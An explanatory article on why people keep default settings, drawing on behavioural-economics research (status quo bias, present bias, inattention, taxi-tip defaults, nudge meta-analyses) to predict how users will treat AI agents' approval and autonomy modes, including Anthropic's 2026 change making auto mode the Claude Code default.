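# How strongly people keep default settings, and what that predicts for AI autonomy settings

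## What defaults are and how AI agents are set to ask or act

A default is the option that applies if a person does nothing. A phone comes with a ringtone, a web browser comes with a search engine, and some companies enroll new employees in the pension plan unless they fill in a form to opt out. People are free to change these defaults, but many never do, and economists, psychologists and software designers have spent decades studying why. AI agents are a recent addition to the subject. An agent ships with a default for how much it may do without asking its user, and during 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reversed that default for most of its customers.

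A scheme is opt-in if people who do nothing are left out of it, and opt-out if they are included. The alternative to both is active choice, where there is no preset and people must pick an option. For example, an installer can require the user to tick either "ask me first" or "go ahead" before it continues.

### Stay rate and default effect

Two numbers measure how strongly people keep a default. The stay rate is the share of people still on the default after a stated time. The default effect is how many more people end up with an option when it is the default than when it is not.

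The share of users who keep a default, or the stay rate, can differ considerably from the default's effect. Suppose a company sells an agent with two settings, "ask" and "auto", and ships it to two large, randomly chosen groups of users. One group starts on "ask" and the other on "auto". After three months, the stay rate is 60% in the first group and 90% in the second, where the other 10% have switched to "ask". The default effect is the difference between the groups in the share who end up on "ask", which is 60 minus 10, or 50 percentage points.

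The 90% figure alone makes the default look more powerful than it is, because 40% of the "ask" group switched to "auto" on their own. If nobody picks a setting just because it wasn't the preset, then 10% of users choose "ask" whatever the preset, 40% choose "auto" whatever the preset, and 50% keep whichever setting the company shipped. Nearly half of the people who stayed on "auto" would have switched to it if the preset had been "ask".

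With only two options, the default effect equals the sum of the two stay rates minus 100%, which here is 60 + 90 − 100 = 50 points. One stay rate alone therefore gives only an upper limit on the default effect. If 90% of people given "auto" keep it, the default effect is 90 points if everyone given "ask" also keeps that setting, and zero if only 10% do. A company that ships the same preset to everybody learns only one of the two stay rates and has to guess the other.

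### What an agent does and where it stops

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" for a system that combines a large language model with other software to run external tools. The model produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions. For example, a programmer using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, might type "find out why the login test fails and fix it" into a terminal (a window for text commands) or a code editor. The agent reads files, edits some of them, runs the test with an operating system command, reads the result, and tries again if the test still fails.

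Before any of these steps, the program can stop and show an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. The wording varies by product. In the side panel of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, the user can choose "Allow this time only", "Allow all for this website" or "Deny", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. "Allow all" creates an allow rule, a standing permission that stops prompts for one kind of action. A user can therefore loosen the settings gradually by answering prompts, without opening a settings menu.

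### From read-only to bypass mode

An autonomy setting fixes which actions an agent may take without asking. Claude Code has six, which Anthropic calls permission modes and which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out with their uses. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, splits the matter in two. As OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains, a sandbox (a fence that the operating system enforces) limits what the agent can reach, and a separate approval policy fixes when it must stop and ask. The main settings of the two products, from tight to loose, are these:

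| Setting | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Codex, read-only | Reading files, answering questions | The user approves or refuses |
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading files | The user approves or refuses |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Reading, editing files, common file commands such as copy and move, all within the working folder | The user approves or refuses |
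| Codex, "Auto" preset | Reading, editing and running commands in the working folder, with no network access | The user approves or refuses |
| Codex, auto-review | The same as in the "Auto" preset | A reviewing AI decides on most requests |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Nearly everything that passes an automatic check | The check blocks the action, and after repeated blocks the user decides |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Nearly everything, with no check | A few drastic actions still bring up a prompt |
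| Codex, full access | Everything, with no sandbox | Nothing is left to approve |

Claude Code has two other modes outside this order. In plan mode, the agent explores and drafts a plan but doesn't edit the source code until the user accepts it. In "don't ask" mode, the program refuses any action nobody has approved in advance, which suits unattended scripts.

In an auto mode, an automatic check decides on most of an agent's actions instead of the user. Despite its name, the Codex "Auto" preset is not an auto mode, because the user still answers every request the agent raises; auto-review is closer to one. Bypass mode has no prompts and no automatic check. Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, and OpenAI marks its own version, nicknamed "yolo", as not recommended.

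The table also shows that settings that ask by default can interrupt at very different rates. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a programmer gets a prompt for nearly every edit and most commands. With the Codex preset, a programmer can work inside the project folder for a long time and get a prompt only when the agent needs the network or a file elsewhere. A comparison of how long people put up with each setting would have to account for this difference.

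### Who can set the default

A user's starting mode may come from several hands. When someone opens a new terminal session, Claude Code goes down a list and stops at the first entry that applies:

1. an instruction that the user types for that single session;
2. a settings file, which may belong to the organisation, the project or the user;
3. the vendor's built-in default.

When settings files conflict, a value from the organisation's or project's file overrides the user's own. Administrators distribute the organisation's file as managed settings, which they fix for everyone there. A project's file is shared with the code, so everyone who works on the project starts in the same mode. For an employee, the administrator's choice works like the vendor's in that it applies unless the employee does something.

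Anthropic does not let a project file start anyone in auto mode or bypass mode. The file can set any other mode, so a repository from the internet may still start a terminal session in accept edits, even if the user's own file sets Manual. Administrators can set a starting mode, but employees can still switch away from it during a session. Administrators can also disable auto mode, which removes it from the menu, and an employee who requests it at the start of a session gets Manual instead.

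Codex has similar layers of settings: session flags, a personal configuration file and requirements set by an administrator, who can restrict which kinds of reviewer may decide on approvals. On launch, Codex recommends the "Auto" preset for folders with version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, and read-only for folders without it.

Some products have settings that users cannot change, so these are not defaults. When Michael and Roesner walked through five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, they found no way to turn off approvals in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode or to grant them in advance. Users who keep such a setting therefore provide no evidence of how strongly people keep defaults.

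How long a choice lasts differs too. In Claude Code, a user can change the mode during a session with a keystroke, but the next new session takes its mode from the list above again unless the user edits a settings file. The Chrome side panel keeps the user's last choice for future sessions. If a study measures the share of sessions run in the default mode, a programmer who switches to Manual with the keystroke every morning counts as having left the default. If it measures the share of people with no entry in their settings file, the same programmer counts as having kept it.

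### The change of default in 2026

Claude Code originally required approval by default for every file edit and shell command. Users could avoid the prompts only through allow rules, looser modes or the bypass. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a middle option on 24 March 2026. It was opt-in, so developers had to enable the mode with a special command or a settings switch and then select it. Anthropic first released it as a research preview on its Team plan and said Enterprise and API customers (those who pay for direct access to the models) would get it within days. The mode became generally available on 10 July.

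Anthropic announced the reversal on 7 August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. From 14 August, new sessions on the individual plans, Pro and Max, and on the Team plan would start in auto mode. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which the automatic check stopped more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts did. The effect on each user depended on what that user or an administrator had done beforehand.

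- People who had never set a starting mode went over to auto automatically. They saw a notice the first time it happened.
- People whose own settings file named another mode kept it. Claude Code could ask them once whether they wanted to switch to auto, and if they declined, the file stayed as it was.
- People whose mode came from managed settings or a project file saw no change.
- Customers on the Enterprise plan, on the API or on cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry stayed opt-in, to give administrators time to review the change. Their administrators could already make auto the default through managed settings.

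Users who ignore the one-time question keep their old setting, so it isn't an active choice, though it resembles one. It is a nudge towards auto for the people who had already shown they cared about the setting.

The rollout has two flaws as a measurement of the default effect. Anthropic sorted users by their past behaviour, moving those who had never changed the setting and leaving alone mostly those who had. A week before the switch, it also stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the extra computation that the automatic check needs, so any rise in the use of auto mode after mid-August combines the effects of the new default and the lower price.

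### Where the defaults stand in December 2026

Enterprise customers kept the old default for some weeks longer. In August, Anthropic planned to extend the new default to them within about a month. Its changelog dates the change to 25 September for cloud services and 28 September for "every plan and provider". A day later, Anthropic extended the one-time question to users on those cloud services who had set another mode. By late November, it described auto as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code (a widely used editor) sessions on all plans, provided the software is up to date. An enterprise that holds back updates may still start its staff in Manual.

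Organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, are an exception. They start in Manual, although their staff can switch. Unattended scripted runs also start in Manual on current versions, and an action that needs approval fails unless somebody has allowed it beforehand.

The Claude apps for general users followed more slowly. On 21 October Anthropic turned auto mode on by default in Claude Science, where the mode was available. The next day it announced that auto would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. In Cowork, its agent for office tasks, the modes are named "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and, for the bypass, "Skip all approvals". In late November the new default was still rolling out to Team customers. On Team plans, the organisation's owner has a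 switch that controls whether new tasks start in "Automatically approve". The switch is on by default, so members get auto mode if neither they nor the owner change anything. Members who had already picked a mode keep it.

Enterprise tasks in Cowork still start in "Manually approve", except those in the Chrome side panel. The same company can therefore have programmers who start in auto mode and office staff who start by approving each step, without anyone there having chosen either setting.

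According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's documentation, Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, and the user has to opt in to auto-review. Michael and Roesner saw the same behaviour in their walkthrough at about that time. OpenAI may have changed it since.

### What rides on the preset

If most users keep the default, the vendor largely decides how much work people delegate to agents and how much of it they review beforehand. Suppose the invented company again, now with a million users, changes its preset from "ask" to "auto". The number of users who approve actions themselves falls from 600,000 to 100,000, even if none of the 500,000 who stop has an opinion about the setting. If the default effect is small, users' own preferences mostly determine how much they delegate and review.

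The effect of a default may depend heavily on whether it sets the agent to ask or to act. Leaving a default takes time, effort and attention. In Claude Code, the keystroke for switching modes is equally easy in both directions, but users in Manual mode get more reminders that they can switch. Most of their prompts for shell commands include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", while users in auto mode see one notice at the start. If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, prompts return temporarily, but approving the prompted action puts the session back in auto mode.

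## Why people stay with a default, in theory

People tend to keep the arrangement they already have, even when changing it would cost nothing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) named this tendency in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* and measured it with questionnaires given to 486 students. In one question, students had to imagine inheriting from a great-uncle and choose among several investments. Some read that they had inherited a sum of money. Others read that a large part of the inheritance was already in one of the investments and could be moved at insignificant cost.

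Most options drew more students when they were the status quo. If N is the share who chose an option when none had that position, the answers to all the questions roughly followed two formulas:

- share choosing the option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N
- share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83N

The difference is a default effect of 17 percentage points. If two options would otherwise be chosen equally often, making one of them the status quo shifts the split to about 59 to 41. The students had to tick a box either way, so effort can't explain the gap. They were also answering hypothetical questions with no money at stake.

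Harvard employees, whose choices had real stakes, could change their health plan every year, but only about 3% did. They might have stayed because they liked their plans, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared employees of similar age who had enrolled at different times. Among those aged 32 to 41, about 12% of recent enrollees chose the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980. The recent enrollees had no existing plan to keep, so they were something like an active-choice group.

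### Switching cost

The switching cost is whatever it takes to leave a default. For an autonomy setting, that includes finding out that the setting exists, judging how far to trust the agent, and pressing the key to change it. A patient person compares this one-time effort with all the future losses from keeping the default, and switches if the losses are greater. If people decide this way, more of them should leave a default when it serves them worse, when switching gets easier, and when they expect to live with the setting for longer.

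Small switching costs shouldn't keep patient people on a default for long. If a poor setting wastes one minute a day and takes ten minutes to change, changing it saves time after ten days, so anyone who expects to use the agent for a year should do it at once. In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) point out that studies that use switching costs alone to explain why people keep their health plans therefore need implausibly large costs, about $2,000 a year in one study. Pension researchers have run into the same problem.

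### Present bias and a rule for switching

A small inconvenience can deter people from changing a default much more if they give extra weight to what they feel now. Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused preferences" for all models with this feature. Present bias is a special case. Its simplest form uses one number, b, for the weight a person gives today to everything that happens after today. This weight is 1 for a patient person and lower for a present-biased person.

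Suppose that switching costs k minutes, once, and that the default costs L minutes a day. The person expects to switch tomorrow if not today. If the person feels the daily loss at once, as with prompts, the two plans compare as follows:

- switching today costs k;
- switching tomorrow costs L today and k tomorrow, and tomorrow's k weighs only bk now.

The person switches today if k is less than L + bk, which is the same as

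L > (1 − b)k.

If the person feels the loss only later, as with an agent's mistake that surfaces next week, today's loss also shrinks, to bL. The person then switches today if k is less than bL + bk, or

L > (1 − b)k / b.

With b = 1, both thresholds are zero, because a patient person who means to switch gains nothing by waiting. With a lower b, a loss below the threshold can go on forever, because each day the person makes the same comparison and again plans to switch the next day.

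### Sixty prompts a day

If b = 0.7 and k = 10 minutes, the thresholds are 3 minutes a day for a loss felt immediately and about 4.3 minutes a day for a loss felt later.

A user on "ask" who gets 60 prompts a day and spends 5 seconds on each loses 5 minutes a day, all of it immediately. That is more than the 3 minutes a day needed to make the user switch, so the user leaves "ask". A user on "auto" gets no prompts, but once in 500 days the agent does something that takes 8 hours to repair. That loss averages about 1 minute a day, less than the 4.3 minutes needed to make the user switch, so the user stays on "auto".

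All of these inputs are invented, and changing any one of them far enough reverses one result or the other:

| Input | Value in the example | The user on "ask" stays if it is | The user on "auto" leaves if it is |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Switching cost, k | 10 minutes | above about 17 minutes | below about 2 minutes |
| Weight on the future, b | 0.7 | below 0.5 | above about 0.91 |
| Prompts a day | 60 | below 36 | – |
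| Time for each prompt | 5 seconds | below 3 seconds | – |
| Time lost in a mishap | 8 hours | – | above about 36 hours |
| Days between mishaps | 500 | – | below about 112 |

Software designers control the switching cost, k, most directly. A "don't ask again" button in the prompt cuts k from minutes to seconds. If reading and pressing it takes 5 seconds, the threshold falls to 1.5 seconds a day, and a single prompt takes longer than that. The button usually creates an allow rule for one kind of action, so users leave "ask" gradually. Users on "auto" see no such button. By the same rule, many of them would also leave if a button cut their whole switching cost to a few seconds. The difference between the two groups therefore depends on "auto" users having to do more than press a key, such as finding out that they have a choice and working out how risky the agent is.

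The example also ignores the drawbacks of the setting a user switches to. Switching from "ask" to "auto" brings a risk of mishaps, and switching from "auto" to "ask" brings prompts. Counting these drawbacks changes little for the person above. Leaving "ask" saves them 5 minutes a day now and adds about 1 minute later, so it is still worth doing today. If they start on "auto", they have no reason to switch, so they end up on "auto" whichever default the company ships.

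The default matters more for someone whose agent goes wrong often. Suppose an 8-hour mishap happens every 60 days, and approving actions by hand would prevent it. Mishaps then take up an average of 8 minutes a day and prompts take up 5, so "ask" is the better setting by 3 minutes. But the person counts the 8 minutes as only 5.6 because they lie in the future, while the prompts start immediately. Switching today instead of tomorrow therefore gains only 0.6 minutes, far below the 3-minute threshold for switching. This person keeps whichever setting the company ships, "auto" or "ask".

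This delay depends on the user believing they will switch tomorrow. If the same user foresees that they will switch only in three days, waiting amounts to 4.8 minutes by their own weights, so switching today is better. Procrastination of this kind requires people to misjudge what they will do later as well as dislike effort now.

The length of "now" also matters. Assuming an eight-hour day, a user on "ask" who plans to change the setting in an hour, instead of tomorrow, sits through less than 40 seconds of prompts while waiting. If the user gives everything beyond that hour the lower weight, they postpone the switch, and can do so again an hour later. The shorter the delay people promise themselves, the less effort switching has to take to keep them on the default. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022) take this to the limit in a model of retirement saving, where changing the default savings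 rate takes vanishingly small but nonzero effort.

### Inattention

Someone who never thinks about a setting doesn't weigh the pros and cons of changing it. If inattention is the main reason people keep defaults, the share who keep one should hardly depend on how bad it is, and people should switch when something draws their attention to it.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues tested this with Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme for the elderly. When a plan stops being free to people on low incomes, the programme moves its low-income members to another plan at random unless they choose one themselves. Some land in a plan that covers few of their drugs. Members whose new plan was among the worst fits cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, against 4.3% for the others. Yet people with the worst-fitting plan were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose a plan themselves than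 people with the best-fitting one.

A model with switching cost alone can reproduce these numbers only if 92.4% of people face a cost above $1,040 and 3.4% face none, which would be very odd. It would also allow only about 4% of people to choose actively on some occasions and not on others, but 26.5% did so in a separate group whose plans had left the market. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues concluded that temporary changes in attention, unrelated to what people stand to lose, explain much of who opts out. Elderly people with a drug plan may differ from programmers who watch an agent work all day, but the result is a reason not to rely too much on the switching rule. A user on "auto" may lose far more than 4.3 minutes a day and still not think about the setting.

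An approval prompt, on the other hand, appears dozens of times a day. But it draws attention to one action rather than to the setting, unless it also offers a way to change the setting, as most prompts for shell commands in Claude Code do.

### Implied endorsement

Some people take a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser considered this explanation for answers to a question about a safety budget, where the students had little information and could plausibly assume that someone had chosen the current split for a good reason. Unlike procrastination, this belief can keep people on a default even when switching takes no effort and they have thought about it. It should most affect people who know little and trust the vendor, and least affect experts with their own view of the risks.

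People can also reject what a default seems to recommend. In *Default Tips*, a study of more than 13 million New York taxi rides, Haggag and Paci (2014) found that higher suggested tips raised the amounts people paid. But more passengers left no tip on their card when the suggestions were higher. A very permissive default might likewise drive some cautious users to the strictest setting.

### Loss aversion and anchoring

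Loss aversion means that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining the same thing. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, give the example of an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle. When the price had risen to $200, the economist would neither sell a bottle nor buy another.

If people measure gains and losses from the default, each way of leaving it looks worse than it would to a neutral observer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked some students how much extra rent they would pay to move a firm from an old building to a better one, and others how large a rent cut they would need to move the other way. The landlord would cover the moving expenses. On the same scale, the answers averaged about 10% for moving to the better building and 22% for moving to the old one. Similarly, a user on "ask" would feel the loss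 of control more than the time saved, and a user on "auto" would feel the interruptions more than the added safety. Loss aversion alone therefore strengthens both defaults and gives little reason to expect one to be stronger than the other.

It can't be the whole explanation, since the students also favoured the status quo in questions with no obvious gains or losses, such as the colour of a car. Another possible explanation is anchoring, where people start from the current value and adjust too little. In a question about sharing water between a town and its farmers, raising the town's previous allocation by 200,000 acre-feet raised the students' own choice by about 50,000. If an autonomy setting has several levels, anchoring predicts small changes from the default. A programmer who dislikes Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, might switch to accept edits and go no further.

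These explanations can all be true at once, and they matter for choosing a default as well as for predicting whether people will keep it. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2011) shows that the best default for workers' pensions depends on which explanations apply.

### What taxi tips reveal about the costs

When passengers in New York's yellow taxis pay by card, a screen suggests tips such as 20%, 25% and 30% of the fare. Passengers can press one of these buttons or type in any amount, including zero. The suggestions are not strictly defaults, because no tip applies if the passenger does nothing. But passengers use the buttons heavily, and the records are detailed enough to separate two of the reasons people stay with a default.

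In *Defaults and Decisions* (*Management Science*), Donkor (2026) fitted a model to 8.6 million tips from 2014. In the model, the opt-out cost is the effort of overriding the suggested tips. The deviation cost is the discomfort of tipping less than the passenger considers ideal, and it grows with the square of the shortfall. A passenger compares the best button with the best tip they could type in, and types if the gain exceeds the opt-out cost.

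For example, a passenger with a $12 fare might consider 15% the ideal tip. The 20% button costs $2.40. Typing a tip slightly below 15% would leave the passenger about 70 cents better off, after allowing for a little discomfort. Donkor's estimates imply an average opt-out cost of about 68 cents, with wide variation, so roughly 36% of such passengers would press the button anyway. With a $30 fare and the same ideal, the gain from typing rises to about $2.10, and only about 5% would press the button.

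According to *Defaults and Decisions*, 84% of people's adherence to the suggested tips comes from the interaction of the two costs, and neither cost can sustain it alone. For example, the passenger with the $12 fare would type in their preferred tip if there were no opt-out cost. Without a deviation cost, they wouldn't mind leaving nothing and could save the full $2.40 by typing zero.

When many passengers tip 20%, they may be doing so because they want to pay that much or because there is a button for it. Donkor therefore measured ideal tips separately, in a survey of 402 New Yorkers who knew the taxis. Respondents used a slider with no preset position to guess the average tip at eleven fares, and earned a bonus for accurate guesses. Their guesses averaged 18.4% and clustered less sharply at the button values than real tips do.

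A percentage button costs more dollars on a longer ride, so passengers have more to gain by typing their own tip. Once the ideals are fixed, the opt-out cost can be estimated from how quickly passengers abandon the buttons as fares rise, and the deviation cost from how far tips fall as a share of the fare. *The Economic Value of Norm Conformity and Menu-Opt-Out Costs* (Donkor, 2021), an earlier working paper, used the same variation in fares.

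In 2010, two suppliers' screens showed different suggested tips at the same time. On fares of $15 or more, 29% of passengers tipped 15% when the screen had a 15% button, compared with 3% when the lowest button was 20%. One supplier replaced its 15% button with a 30% one in February 2011, and Donkor estimated the model separately for the months before and after. Both costs stayed about the same. This suggests that the buttons worked more by making some tips easier to choose than by changing people's idea of a proper tip, which counts against implied endorsement as the explanation here.

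The exact figures are less certain. The average opt-out cost was about 25 cents in 2010 and 2011, far below the 68 cents of 2014. The estimated deviation cost also depends heavily on which survey answers are used. When Donkor used people's views of the appropriate tip instead of their guesses about the average, the parameter behind it was nearly 60 times as large, though the model fitted the data worse. The 84% also depends on the fact that a passenger who felt no obligation to tip would pay nothing. That is specific to tipping, so it would be a mistake to apply the number to software.

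The kind of opt-out cost carries over better to AI autonomy settings. Passengers can't put off the tip until tomorrow, so procrastination doesn't explain the cost. In the working paper, the opt-out cost fell by a factor of 18 when the fare was a multiple of $10, which makes percentages easy to work out. Most of the cost was apparently mental arithmetic. "People would rather avoid computing 17% of $13.75," Donkor told Stanford GSB (2021). Judging how far to trust an agent is harder than that, and a keyboard shortcut for changing the setting doesn't make the judgment easier.

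### Why a default that interrupts should be weaker

If switching costs, present bias and inattention explain why people keep defaults, people should be less likely to keep "ask" than "auto", and less likely still when "ask" interrupts them more often. A default that interrupts people imposes a loss they feel immediately, reminds them of the setting, and often lets them change it on the same screen. Any harm from a default that doesn't interrupt them is rare and comes later.

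Research on cookie banners offers some support for the idea that the main burden of choosing is having to do it repeatedly. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) estimated in *Designing Consent* that improving the banners would help users much less than letting them choose once for the whole browser, which saves them the time of deciding again at every site.

Comparing stay rates alone wouldn't test the prediction, because more people may simply prefer "auto". In the invented company with two randomly chosen groups of users, that could explain why 40% left "ask" and only 10% left "auto". A third group that had to make an active choice would help to show whether it does. Suppose that 55% of that group pick "auto" and 45% pick "ask", and that these choices reflect what people want. Then 40 of every 55 users who wanted "auto" switched from "ask", or 73%, while only 10 of every 45 who wanted "ask"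 switched from "auto", or 22%. The prediction is that the first percentage will be higher. A company could also start everyone on "ask" and randomly vary how many actions need approval. More people should leave as the number of prompts rises.

There are good reasons to think the prediction could fail. A vendor that ships "ask" as the default seems to be telling users that the agent needs watching, and warnings on the looser modes reinforce this. Fear of blame may matter even more. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite evidence that people regret a bad outcome more when it follows from a new action than when it follows from doing nothing. Their example is parents who would never leave a sleeping baby alone for 15 minutes to run an errand, but would take the baby along in the car, which is arguably far more dangerous. A programmer who loses a database after turning off the prompts has to explain that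 choice to colleagues, while one who never changed the setting can blame the vendor or the administrator.

The switching rule can also include blame. The user with 60 prompts a day would stay on "ask" if the embarrassment of a mishap felt as bad as losing another 16 hours of work, on top of the 8 hours of repairs. That seems plausible for someone who works on a bank's payment system.

Users can also keep "ask" but spend less time on it. Someone who approves each prompt in one second, without reading it, loses only 1 minute a day and has little reason to change the setting. Habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt that appears repeatedly, could therefore raise the share of users who keep "ask" while removing most of the protection it was meant to give.

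Endorsement and blame can also keep people on "auto". When the vendor makes "auto" the default, staying with it looks like following advice, and the vendor shares the blame for a mishap. Endorsement and blame would overturn the prediction only if they favoured "ask" over "auto" by enough to outweigh the effect of the prompts. One sign of that would be if people who work on live systems stayed with "ask" more often than people with hobby projects who get the same number of prompts a day.

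## What randomised experiments find about the size of default effects

In experiments with two options, making an option the default increases the share of people who end up with it by about 27 percentage points on average. This figure comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled 58 datasets from laboratory and field experiments with 73,675 people. Of those datasets, 38 recorded a choice between two options. Each experiment compared an opt-out group with an opt-in group, so the 27 points are a default effect as defined above.

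An effect of 27 points means that the two stay rates add up to 127%, or about 64% each if they are equal. More than a third of the people in a typical experiment switched away from the default they were given. The invented company's default effect is much larger, at 50 points.

### What an effect size of 0.68 means

Some of the experiments recorded a yes-or-no choice, and others recorded an amount, such as a donation. To combine them, Jachimowicz and colleagues converted every result to Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person is from the average). The average d was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. If the standard deviation of donations is $5, for example, a d of 0.68 means people in the opt-out group give $3.40 more on average.

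For yes-or-no choices, the conversion uses the shares of people who choose the option. If p is the share when the option is the default and q the share when it isn't, then

d = 2 arcsin(√p) − 2 arcsin(√q).

The same d can stand for quite different numbers of percentage points, depending on how popular the option is to begin with:

| Share choosing the option when it is not the default | Share when it is the default, if d = 0.68 | Default effect |
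| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10% | 38% | 28 points |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| 80% | 98% | 18 points |

If 80% of users would switch to "auto" anyway, making it the default can't add more than 20 points.

### Large differences between experiments

Effects varied widely around the average. The default had a significant positive effect in 46 of the 58 datasets, had no significant effect in ten, and backfired in the other two. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites a default that backfired with parents deciding whether their sons should have the HPV vaccine. When the default was no vaccination, 75% chose the vaccine, but only 52% did when vaccination was the default.

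Only about 2% of the variation between the results comes from chance differences in who took part. Nearly two-thirds of the variation is between studies in the same article, even though they had the same researchers. Someone who plans to change a default therefore can't assume the change will have a 27-point effect, or even an effect in the right direction.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that, other things equal, d was 0.89 higher in decisions about buying something and 0.60 lower in environmental decisions. Effects did not differ systematically between laboratory and field experiments, or between choices with and without real financial consequences.

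Two trained raters also judged how far each design relied on three of the mechanisms that could explain default effects:

- **Implied endorsement.** Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 2 went with a d that was 0.32 higher.
- **The default as status quo.** If people were likely to see the default as something they already had, d was 0.31 higher, though this result was weaker in a robustness check.
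- **Ease.** Designs in which staying was the easier option had no larger effects than others.

The meta-analysis found no effect of how easy it was to leave the default, but leaving took about the same small effort in most of the experiments, so they were a poor test of whether effort keeps people on a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast these experiments with Chile, where people could at first opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later needed a notarised statement. Autonomy settings also differ in how hard they are to leave, so the lack of an effect in the meta-analysis is weak evidence about them.

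Laboratory experiments by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) directly tested the result on endorsement and support it. People's willingness to accept a default depended on how closely their interests matched those of whoever set it. They were also more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. A vendor whose customers trust it should therefore be able to influence more of them with a preset than with a recommendation in the documentation.

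The measured features together explain only a small part of the variation in effect size. About 92% of the remaining variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

### Publication bias

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so averages of published results tend to be too high. This problem has been central to a dispute about nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that forbid nothing and barely alter financial incentives. Nudges include defaults, reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with neighbours.

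Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled about 450 effects from more than 200 publications in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2021). The average effect size was d = 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. Defaults were at the top of the range at 0.62, close to the figure from Jachimowicz and colleagues. But small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a typical sign of publication bias.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of how results get selected for publication. The average effect of all nudges fell from d = 0.43 to 0.04. They estimated defaults only as part of a group of nudges that change the structure of a choice, which also includes changes to the range of options and to the effort an option takes. The group's average effect fell from 0.58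 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. If people are otherwise evenly split between two options, the corrected figures amount to a default effect of about 6 or 11 percentage points, compared with 33 for a d of 0.68.

Both corrected estimates are very uncertain, with intervals running from zero to more than 0.4, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence on this group undecided. They deliberately wrote "no evidence for" rather than "evidence against" in their title, as they explain in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*.

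Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. However, they named defaults as one of the few exceptions where it is reasonable to expect large and consistent effects. Their only source for this was the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exception is only as reliable as the 58 datasets in that analysis.

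Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias. One test suggested that eight studies with larger-than-average effects were missing, and that adding them would raise d to 0.80. A second test found no significant sign of bias, but they warned that this test can be misleading when results vary as much as they do here. Defaults probably work better than most other nudges, but their true average effect could well be below 0.68.

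DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided selective publication by collecting the trials of two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services and keep records of every trial. In 126 trials with more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. The typical treatment group had about 10,000 people in the nudge units' trials and fewer than 500 in the published ones. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers publish only about one in ten of the trials that find no significant result.

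DellaVigna and Linos excluded trials that changed a default, so their results don't show that defaults also have a sixth of their published effect. The two nudge units had run only one trial of a default anyway, because institutional constraints largely ruled such trials out. The warning about small published experiments still applies to defaults, so a large trial deserves more weight, and one of the largest found a small effect.

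### A default on registering for an exam

American high school students who take Advanced Placement courses can sit an end-of-year exam that may earn them college credit. *Defaults are not a panacea* (Kalkstein, De Lima and colleagues, 2022) tested a default on registration for these exams with 32,508 students in four states. When students first logged in to the course website, about half saw the options "Register" and "Do not register", with neither selected. The others read that they were registered and had to click a different option to withdraw.

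The default raised registration from 90.0% to 91.5%, a d of only about 0.05. The effect was small partly because the comparison group had neither option preselected, which is close to an active choice, while most experiments in the meta-analysis compared opt-out with opt-in. Registration also had little room to rise, since 90% registered without a default. Among students who had to pay the full exam fee, registration rose slightly more, from 84.8% to 87.4%.

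Even this small effect had disappeared by November. Teachers and coordinators had to confirm the registrations by then, without knowing which version of the question a student had seen. After this check, students in the default group were registered for 96.9% of their exams, and the others for 96.8%. In May, students in the default group took 76.9% of their exams, and the others took 77.1%.

The default applied to one decision at the start of the school year, and other people later reopened that decision several times with no default. A default of "ask" has the same weakness if its prompts keep offering a switch to "auto", while a default of "auto" is closer to a registration that nobody checks.

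### Defaults that demand too much

Behlen, Himmler and Jäckle (2023), in *Defaults and effortful tasks*, found that a default's effect faded without anyone revisiting the decision. At a German university where students normally sign up for each exam themselves, the researchers automatically signed up a random half of 349 new business students for all six exams recommended for the first semester. After the sign-up period, these students were registered for 5.69 exams on average, compared with 5.41 in the other group.

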